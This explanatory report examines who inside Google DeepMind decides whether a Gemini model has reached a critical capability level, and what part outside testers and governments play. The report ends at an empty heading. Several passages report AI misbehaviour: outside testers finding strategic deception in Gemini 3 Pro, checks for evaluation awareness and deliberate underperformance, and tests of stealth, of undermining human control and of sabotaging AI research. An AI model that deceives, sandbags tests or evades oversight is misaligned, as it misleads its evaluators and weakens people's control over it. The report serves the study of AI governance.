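# Who decides when a Google DeepMind model has reached a critical capability level

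## What is a critical capability level, and who inside Google judges that a model has reached one?

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, has published a set of rules called the Frontier Safety Framework for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable AI systems. The rules are based on critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Google can release a model that has reached a CCL only after it adds safeguards and someone inside the company accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind has published a fair amount about how this process works but very little about who carries it out.

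Google DeepMind's *frontier safety* page lists four versions of the Framework: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). The basic process has remained in place through these revisions, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still contains a CCL assessment for each area of risk.

### From a threshold to a release

To set a CCL, Google DeepMind's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out five CCLs. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one covers cyber attacks, one covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and two cover the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research. The cyber CCL applies to a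 model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI.

There is no figure for "sufficient" or "severe", though earlier versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had more numbers. In version 2.0 (2025), the matching cyber CCL required the model to cut the cost of such attacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. The thresholds for AI research also lost their numbers. Version 1.0 gave the example of a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress, and version 2.0 used a doubling of AI progress over the rates of 2020 to 2024. From version 3.0 (2025) on, the threshold is only that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A threshold without a number leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it,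 although the old figures were partly illustrations and a tripling of algorithmic progress is hard to measure.

Google DeepMind looks for CCLs with early warning evaluations, which test for particular dangerous abilities. Because it does not test continuously, it sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL, so that a model reaches the threshold before it or its successor reaches the CCL. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines model size, training data and improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It meant to choose tests that a model would pass while it was still more than one such interval below the CCL. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. Google DeepMind now makes a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, and again for later versions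 if they have changed enough.

If a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for cyber attacks, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL, calling on internal and outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Staff then estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the safeguards. If the model has reached the CCL, they must also write a safety case, a checkable written argument that the severe risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind releases the model only after an internal body, which version 3.1 calls "the appropriate governance function", has reviewed all this and decided that the residual risk is acceptable.

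Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. A model at a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

### Five decisions and who holds them

The question of who judges covers several decisions that different people could make: setting the thresholds, finding that a particular model has reached one, approving a response plan (which may need approval), accepting the residual risk before deployment, and periodically reviewing the Framework. The table traces these decisions through the four versions. The word "we" in the table is Google DeepMind's own.

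| Decision | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | "we" | "we" | "we" | "we" |
| Finding that a model has reached one | "we" | "we" | "we" | "we" |
| Approving the response plan | no approver given | bodies "such as" three named councils | no approver given | no approver given |
| Accepting the risk before deployment | no body given | "appropriate corporate governance body" | "appropriate governance function" | "appropriate governance function" |
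| Reviewing the Framework | no body given | "we"; AGI Safety Council reviews implementation | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

The second row answers the question most directly, and it is the same in every version. Version 2.0 is the only version that names councils, and Google DeepMind had them approve the response plan, which comes after the alert, but not decide whether a model had reached a CCL. The document introduces its policy on telling governments with the words "If we assess that a model has reached a CCL", and it never says that "we" means a particular team, committee or officer.

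In version 3.1, the same "we" also decides whether a later version of an already assessed model gets a full assessment. It gets one only if it has meaningful new abilities or markedly better performance, and Google DeepMind believes the change could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, new abilities or better performance were enough by themselves. The extra condition makes sense because it avoids repeating expensive tests for every small update. But Google DeepMind must now judge the risk before doing the assessment that is supposed to inform that judgement, though it may run lighter versions of its tests at that stage.

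Google also holds most of the evidence for the two CCLs on AI research. Google DeepMind accepts that tests for misuse have to err on the side of caution, because outsiders may try harder than Google to draw dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. But it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it allows itself to judge the AI research CCLs partly by how much AI is speeding up its own work. That is probably better evidence than a benchmark score, but outsiders can't check it unless Google shows them.

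More people are named in connection with setting the thresholds than with any of the other decisions. Google DeepMind credited version 1.0 to eight developers led by seven senior people, including Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, and Shane Legg, one of its co-founders. Version 2.0 has a similar list, along with thanks to several outside organisations for their input, including the UK AI Safety Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such list, although Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 to the public under their own names in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Being credited with drafting a version does not mean having the authority to approve it, and none of the versions identifies the person who signed it off.

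This decision affects the others because whoever makes it settles in advance how much argument a later release will require. Version 2.0 had a CCL for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Version 3.0 made this an "illustrative" CCL with no criteria for accepting the risk, and version 3.1 made it a TCL with nearly the same definition. The TCL has a definite process, which the illustrative CCL lacked, but a model that reaches it no longer needs a safety case.

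Version 3.0 removed the names of the councils that approved response plans and did not name any replacement. This matters more because a response plan can do more than list safeguards. Under version 3.1, if Google DeepMind judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". That can be justified, for example when a test triggers the alert too early. But the threshold is then changed because a model has crossed it, and version 3.1 does not require anyone outside the "we" to agree.

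Version 3.0 of the Framework required Google DeepMind to update it at least once a year. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" were to review the new text and an assessment of how well the company had followed the old one. Version 3.1 instead requires a yearly review of the Framework, with updates "where necessary".

Version 3.1 has a new one-paragraph section headed "Governance and Accountability". In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities allocated "across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The section does not identify the reviewers or the person to whom disagreements would be escalated. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section "thin".

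### The three councils

The councils listed in version 2.0 are the closest Google DeepMind has come to naming judges in the Framework. Response plans would go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Read strictly, that wording would allow any one of them, or another body that Google considered appropriate, to approve a plan.

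In April 2025 the AGI Safety Council was led by Legg, whom Google DeepMind (2025) described as its co-founder and chief AGI scientist. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Version 2.0 also gave this council the job of periodically reviewing how the company was implementing the Framework. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group, is also part of Google DeepMind. Its co-chairs in 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility.

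The Trust & Compliance Council, the most obscure of the three, belongs to Google rather than to the laboratory. It may well be separate from a committee with a similar-sounding remit that was described in a shareholder settlement. Insurance Journal (2025) reported mid-year that Google had agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance structure to settle litigation over alleged antitrust violations. Under the settlement, Alphabet, Google's parent company, would create a committee of senior vice presidents for regulatory and compliance matters, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Version 2.0 mentioned the Trust & Compliance Council almost four months before the settlement papers, which described the committee as still to be created.

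A council that must approve a response plan can presumably refuse to, and under version 2.0 such a plan could include a pause. This suggests, but does not establish, that a council could block a release. An unnamed "corporate governance body", which may or may not have been one of the three councils, judged the safety case before a model could be released. The Framework has never included full membership lists, voting rules, or a procedure for when a council objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead. It also doesn't provide for publishing a council's decisions, so any refusal might not have become public.

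It is unclear whether the councils still exist in late 2026. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention them, but Google may not have dissolved them. "The appropriate governance function" could be a vaguer label for the same people, chosen so that an internal reshuffle would not require a new edition.

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes at the top of Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Hassabis remains chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to the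 company's lobbying and policy work. Some inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Those tests probably feed into the CCL assessments. If they do, some of the people version 3.1 calls "we" changed departments a few months after it was published, and the text stayed the same. In 2024 Google had moved staff in the opposite direction, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible-AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

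### What the governance function has to decide

Google DeepMind says more about the standard for accepting risk than about the people who apply it. Version 3.0 was the first to include explicit criteria, and it introduced the conditions with "if, for example". Version 3.1 tightened the wording slightly by changing that phrase to "if".

A finding that a model has reached no CCL or TCL matters a great deal because the model then counts as acceptable without the governance function reviewing a safety case. A model that has reached a misuse threshold is acceptable only if the safeguards on its use have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level and its weights are adequately protected. To judge the residual risk, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other companies'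 public models can already do.

Google DeepMind doesn't define "acceptable" with a number either. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is young. It relies instead on proportionality, which means that safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The company probably can't avoid judgement here, as nobody can calculate the probability that a chatbot contributes to an attack on a power grid. But proportionality involves weighing the cost of safeguards against the harm they prevent. Google bears much of that cost, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so it matters more who does the weighing than it would under a fixed limit.

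Google DeepMind may count the marginal risk of a release as low if another company already offers a public model at the same cyber CCL with weaker safeguards. An attacker refused by Gemini could use that model instead, so Google's release adds little to the total danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, and a developer that ignored it would sometimes hold back a useful model for no gain in safety.

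If every developer reasons this way, the least careful company to reach a given level lowers the standard for all the others, and each of them can truthfully say that its own release changed little. The argument also depends on the rival's model remaining available and badly protected, which may not last. Google DeepMind seems aware of the collective problem, since every version from 2.0 on stresses that some safeguards help society only if the whole industry adopts them. Yet its comparison has become easier to satisfy in one respect. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind might lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than other widely available ones, provided that those had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0 on, the comparison is with public models that have weaker security, and the condition about their record is gone. On the other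 hand, version 3.0 also dropped version 2.0's warning that Google DeepMind's adoption of the whole Framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

For the CCLs on AI research, Google DeepMind considers rivals' abilities when judging whether its security is adequate, but does not list them as a consideration for safeguards on use. For these CCLs, the governance function must also approve some uses inside the company, such as letting a model automate AI research, because harm could begin there without a public release.

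Version 3.1 contains one exemption, which lets Google DeepMind skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first determine that the risk of this release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. Google also judges how many testers count as a "small number". The exemption seems reasonable for a handful of testers, and it is not obviously laxer than version 2.0, which required a governance body's approval only for general public releases.

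In version 1.0, if a model reached the alert stage before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such sentence. External deployment still needs the governance function's approval, so a release can be blocked. Under version 3.1, further development is subject to the condition about security but not the one about safeguards on use. A pause in training would therefore follow only by implication, if Google DeepMind judged its own security inadequate and could find no other ground for calling it sufficient. The text does not mention such a pause or make anyone responsible for ordering it.

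## How has the judgement been made for real models, and what part did outsiders play?

The Framework allows Google DeepMind to decide whether a model has reached a CCL without consulting anyone outside the company or having them test the model. Under version 3.1, the company "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" and takes outside evaluations into account when it thinks either step is appropriate. Outside testers have no right to see a model before its release, and Google has no duty to respond to their findings. In practice, Google has brought in outsiders for several of its leading models, but it has rarely said who they were.

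### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model's testing and limits. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, says in its timeline that Google gave no card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI is a campaign group and a party to the dispute, but its timeline gives exact dates. On April 9 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone testing before release. Fortune (2025) also asked whether Google had submitted the model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain, and got no direct answer. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would accept a car or a plane sold before its safety was checked.

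A six-page model card followed on April 16. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety testing "meager". According to PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google did not name them in the technical reports it published over the next two months either.

Critics said that Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits. A spokesperson told Fortune that this was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model. It is hard to prove that Google broke a promise on outside testing, because the commitments that developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 asked them to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company. The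 complaint about timing is easier to judge, since people were using the model for weeks before Google published any account of its safety tests.

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical capability level (CCL). But it was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for cyber attacks, though the version released in March may not have reached it.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

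Deep Think, a variant of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel, was harder to judge. Google announced in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but it could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical capability level itself.

A panel of eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would help an attacker with few resources. They judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages of an attack. Google named this exercise, together with the model's general abilities, as the main reason for the alert. Although outsiders took part, Google ran the exercise and drew the conclusion.

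A "small set of specialist independent groups" also tested Deep Think using their own methods, which Google compared to an external audit. Auditors normally finish before a company signs its accounts, but when Google published the model card, it had only interim results on CBRN and cyber risks, and the groups were still testing for deceptive alignment, meaning a model that conceals its real aims. Google wrote that its internal tests made it confident the model was below the CCL for deceptive alignment.

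The card is unusually clear about who accepted the risk. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, one of the three councils named in version 2.0, reviewed the safety case before launch, and Google credits it with making "release decisions". Google doesn't name who made the earlier finding about the CCL, which it calls "our assessment", though for the cyber CCLs it refers to "cybersecurity experts" who reviewed the test results.

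Google also wrote that it could not "rule out" that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published three months later, explains the phrase. Google leaves a safety margin because its tests and its understanding of the threats are limited. If the evidence does not show that a model is below a CCL, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. The label means that Google has failed to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, not that it has found the ability, as "reached" would mean.

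For Deep Think the practical consequences were much the same. Google wrote a safety case, trained and filtered the model against dangerous answers, limited how fast people could query it, and set up automated monitoring backed by human review. But version 3.1 of the Framework provides only for models that have reached a threshold and models that have not, so a safety case for a model in between seems to depend more on Google's practice than on its rules. Read literally, the Framework's promise to inform governments also applies only to a model that has reached a CCL.

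Google can also withdraw the label after studying the model further. In November 2025 it reported that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. It did not describe the analysis or say that any outsider took part.

By then version 3.0 had also changed the definition. The old CBRN level concerned significant help to a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing its ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new one also covers attackers with medium resources, but it requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google considers this better calibrated to real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it was newer than Deep Think and outscored it on some biology tests. That finding may well be right, but the changes make the results for the two models hard to compare.

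### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its CCLs, though it came closest in cyber attacks. Google tested the model on two sets of challenges it had developed with an unnamed third party, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of the 11 involved an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them to be cautious. This score put the model over the alert threshold.

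The newer set simulated complete attacks in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of its 13 challenges from start to finish. Google called these results preliminary but relied on them to confirm that the model was below the CCL. It makes sense to replace a test that models have nearly exhausted, but Google did not say what score on the new one would have meant that the model had reached the CCL.

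For CBRN risks, Google describes a "holistic, expert-led decision", with no deciding score, based on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, attack scenarios run by experts, and outside tests. The model's answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web and mostly saved time. For manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards with arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ethics committee staffed by outside academics approved the study and could have vetoed it, but had no veto over the model.

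Outside testers looked at every risk area. In most of them their results resembled Google's, but they also reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists reviewed this result and accepted that such behaviour could affect users in rare situations. They judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

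That argument is reasonable as long as the tests measure what a scheming model would need. Google DeepMind has published a safety case built on the same idea, that a model can be too incapable to scheme. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and raised new concerns serious enough to affect its scope. They could do this because Google had published the safety case, whereas the one for Deep Think was internal.

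The finding for the next model was similar. Google published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to a summary of the same title by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and Google kept its safeguards in place.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google first released it to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On October 13 Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. It published the safety report the same day,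 along with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Press coverage of the release reported that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its CCLs for biological and cyber risks. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the structure of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose chapter on misuse safeguards covers cyber attacks and CBRN risks but has no section on manipulation. Google assessed how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The chapter doesn't confirm the press reports, because Google has also put safeguards on models that had only crossed an alert threshold.

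If the press account is right, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached critical capability levels in two areas, as it could not for Deep Think in one area the year before. Google would then have treated Argon as though it might be at both levels. If it followed the Deep Think precedent, its governance function would have accepted a safety case for each level before the general release. Google released both models despite the uncertainty about their capabilities.

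The cyber defenders' "guardrail-free" access suggests that Google removed some of the refusals that ordinary users would meet and relied on vetting the defenders instead. Version 3.1 lets Google count a small, private release as less risky than a public one, which could justify this. The exemption for small groups of trusted testers might also have let Google give the defenders access before it had made a full capability assessment, but it is unclear whether Google used it. The defenders had the model for almost two weeks before the public had a safety report.

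In its CBRN assessment, Google also examined "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", meaning that a model might recognise a test and do worse on purpose. This could undermine all these tests, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. The report is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for CBRN, cyber attacks and manipulation, each about a page long. Length is a poor measure of outsiders' influence, but Google clearly made most of the published case itself.

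Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28. Nearly four weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon. The missing card does not show that Google skipped an assessment. Under version 3.1, models that derive mainly from the same foundational training run count as versions of one model, and a later version does not always need a full assessment. If Carbon is a later version of the same model as Argon, Argon's findings may carry over to it.

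### Who the testers were

Google chooses the outside groups itself, for their expertise and experience in testing models. It did not name them in the documents for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and for Gemini 3 Pro it wrote "third party evaluator(s)", so it is unclear whether there was more than one. Google gave its own summary of each result, but did not say how many days the groups had, whether they could test a version without safeguards, or whether they were free to publish.

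The testers saw at least some form of these models before release. They tested a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google decided that the final version had not changed enough to matter. They had not finished testing Deep Think by launch.

A reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Gemini 3 Pro documents objected in a comment that the testers were not named. The reader argued that named testers could confirm at release that Google had its basic facts right and that they had seen nothing alarming, even if their full reports took longer. There may be good reasons to keep some testers' names secret in work on weapons, but those reasons seem much weaker for a group that tests whether a chatbot deceives its users.

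Google has named outsiders in other settings. For Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Google co-founded, coordinated the trial and paid for part of it. The trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results were indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

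In December 2025 Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a wider agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, but it focused on research. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) named four partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model. The partners' questions stayed in a cryptographic "box" to keep them from the developer, so that nobody could use them to prepare later models. This arrangement does not settle who decides what the results mean.

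The seven external experts influenced at least one finding, that Deep Think had crossed the CBRN alert threshold. The independent groups seem to have had less effect. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google checked whether their findings were consistent with its own tests and reported that they "informed the CCL determination", but it gave no example of a verdict that changed. Checking for consistency also made Google's results the standard, and if the two had disagreed, Google would have decided which to believe.

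### The AI research levels

The CCLs on AI research are the hardest for outsiders to check. Google's main published test for them has been RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. Google leaves out two of the tasks because they need internet access. Deep Think's average score was 0.96, where 1 matches a reference solution written by a human. Google judged this to be below its alert threshold but did not say what the threshold was. The detailed answer in the card on whether the model had reached the CCL for speeding up AI research was "Likely no", but the summary table listed the result as "CCL not reached".

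Outsiders can run RE-Bench, but it is only a proxy. A model reaches the acceleration CCL when someone has used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. To establish this, an assessor would have to know how fast Google's researchers worked before and after they had the model, and then separate the model's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. The automation CCL refers to "any team of researchers at Google" and to comparable costs, so assessing it also requires knowing about the company's teams and budgets.

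This is why version 3.1 lets Google use evidence of its own progress, and Google looked beyond benchmarks when it assessed Argon. It reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some components of the work were "getting automated" while humans remained involved. The two statements are compatible because a research project can only go as fast as its slowest stage. An AI system could do most of the coding and still leave the overall pace almost unchanged if people were slow to choose experiments or interpret the results. But the finding depends largely on what "significant" and "end-to-end" mean, and Google decides how to apply those terms.

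The outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro in this area addressed a different danger, that the model could sabotage AI research. The testers found that it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex tasks.

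## What part would governments and international bodies have?

The Framework gives governments no say in whether a Gemini model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). Its one clause about informing them applies in few cases. Laws and agreements outside the Framework give governments a larger role, and officials in the European Union and the United States now have ways to take a model off the market. Hassabis has also proposed an independent body that would test every leading model before release.

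### The disclosure clause

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "exploring internal policies" for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". These vaguely described policies could have included raising an alert as soon as a model met an evaluation threshold, which comes before a CCL, and later reporting how well the safeguards worked.

Version 2.0 made the commitment firmer but narrowed the trigger. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new clause as an example of working "collaboratively with partners across society", and versions 3.0 and 3.1 kept it almost unchanged. Under the current text, Google DeepMind expects to tell a government about a model only if five conditions hold:

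1. Google assesses that the model has reached a CCL. An alert threshold or a tracked capability level is not enough.
2. The risk is "unmitigated".
3. The risk is "material".
4. The risk is to "overall public safety".
5. Sharing the information would "facilitate safety of frontier AI".

Google judges whether all five conditions are met. If they are, it "aims" to share information with "appropriate government authorities", but it does not specify which country's authorities or how soon it would tell them. The information may include the model's characteristics, the test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Google can withhold material it considers proprietary or sensitive.

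Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the critical capability level for cyber attacks, and the governance function accepts the safety case for its safeguards. Google then considers the risk mitigated, so the clause's second condition is not met. Google can release the model even though it believes the model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards, and the Framework does not require it to tell any government beforehand.

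If the governance function finds the safeguards inadequate, the clause could apply, but the Framework would also forbid the release. The clause mainly covers models that Google is holding back and released models whose safeguards later fail. A warning about an unreleased model could still be valuable, because other developers may be only months away from the same ability. But governments would get no warning under the clause if Google overestimated its safeguards and released the model, which is probably the mistake they would most want to catch.

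On a more generous reading, any model that reaches a CCL may pose an unmitigated risk until Google finishes the safeguards, and Google might inform governments during that time. But Google could equally decide that a model kept inside the company poses no material risk to the public. On either reading, governments would get information, but the clause gives them no right to test the model, dispute Google's finding or delay the release.

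### What laws and other agreements add

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest formal rules. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. In 2025 Google signed the accompanying code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, Google must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, by the time it puts the model on the European market. In some cases it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The code also requires independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions, whereas the Framework leaves them to Google's discretion.

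Google still makes the first decision under the code and needs no permission to release a model. But since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, require Google to restrict or withdraw the model.

The code may also explain some of the wording in version 3.1. Under the code, companies should define responsibilities for managing risk "across all levels of the organisation", and Google uses the same phrase in its new governance section. The AI Office may know more than the public about who holds those responsibilities, because the code entitles it to see an unredacted framework.

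California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires large developers to publish information about risk. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reaching a critical capability level does not by itself count as an incident. Under this law, the state does not test models and cannot forbid a release, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

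SB 53 also requires developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including before release. For Google, these summaries could include findings on the two AI research CCLs.

Government testing institutes can examine a model directly, but only with the company's consent. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that Britain's AI Security Institute had received early access to the model. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have taken part in a safety evaluation programme at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body can block a release under these arrangements.

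The United States' position became less clear in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the arrangement as licensing in practice. Google therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, even though the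 framework is officially voluntary.

International organisations have a much smaller role. Google describes the Framework in a report on a transparency site run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD collects such reports but does not test the models.

| Arrangement | Does the state receive a report? | Can it test the model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
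| The Framework's clause | Only if all five conditions hold | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes | It gives no prior approval, but can order a withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | It has its own test results | If Google agrees | No |
| CAISI in the US | It has its own test results | If Google agrees | No |
| US framework of June 2026 | It gets access to the model | If the developer takes part | Not under the framework, but officials have used export controls |

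None of these arrangements requires a state to decide whether a model has reached a CCL, because CCLs are Google's own categories. The AI Office would apply the tests in European law if it ordered Google to withdraw a Gemini model, and Google's finding about the CCL could remain unchanged.

### Hassabis's proposals before July 2026

Hassabis called for international oversight before the Framework existed. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments. He hoped that an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, would follow, to do shared research on AI safety. He said that a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might also one day audit AI systems.

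A year later Hassabis and Manyika (2024) supported work towards a regulatory framework that "fosters innovation". James Manyika is a senior Google executive.

By early 2025 Hassabis was describing three institutions that would work together. The first, modeled on CERN, would have researchers from many countries cooperate on artificial general intelligence to make it as safe as possible. The second, like the IAEA, would watch for unsafe projects, and the third, like the United Nations, would give many countries a say in how people use the systems.

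Of these, an agency modeled on the IAEA would come closest to an outside judge of thresholds. The IAEA itself mostly verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report what they find, and its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot close a reactor. An AI agency with similar powers could expose a company that had misjudged a model, but the company or its government would still decide whether to release it. A shared laboratory or a forum like the UN would not need to judge individual models.

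At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called for international minimum standards for releasing AI systems. When asked about a pause in development, he indicated that he would support one if every other company and country joined. At an event in June, he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

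### The Standards Body

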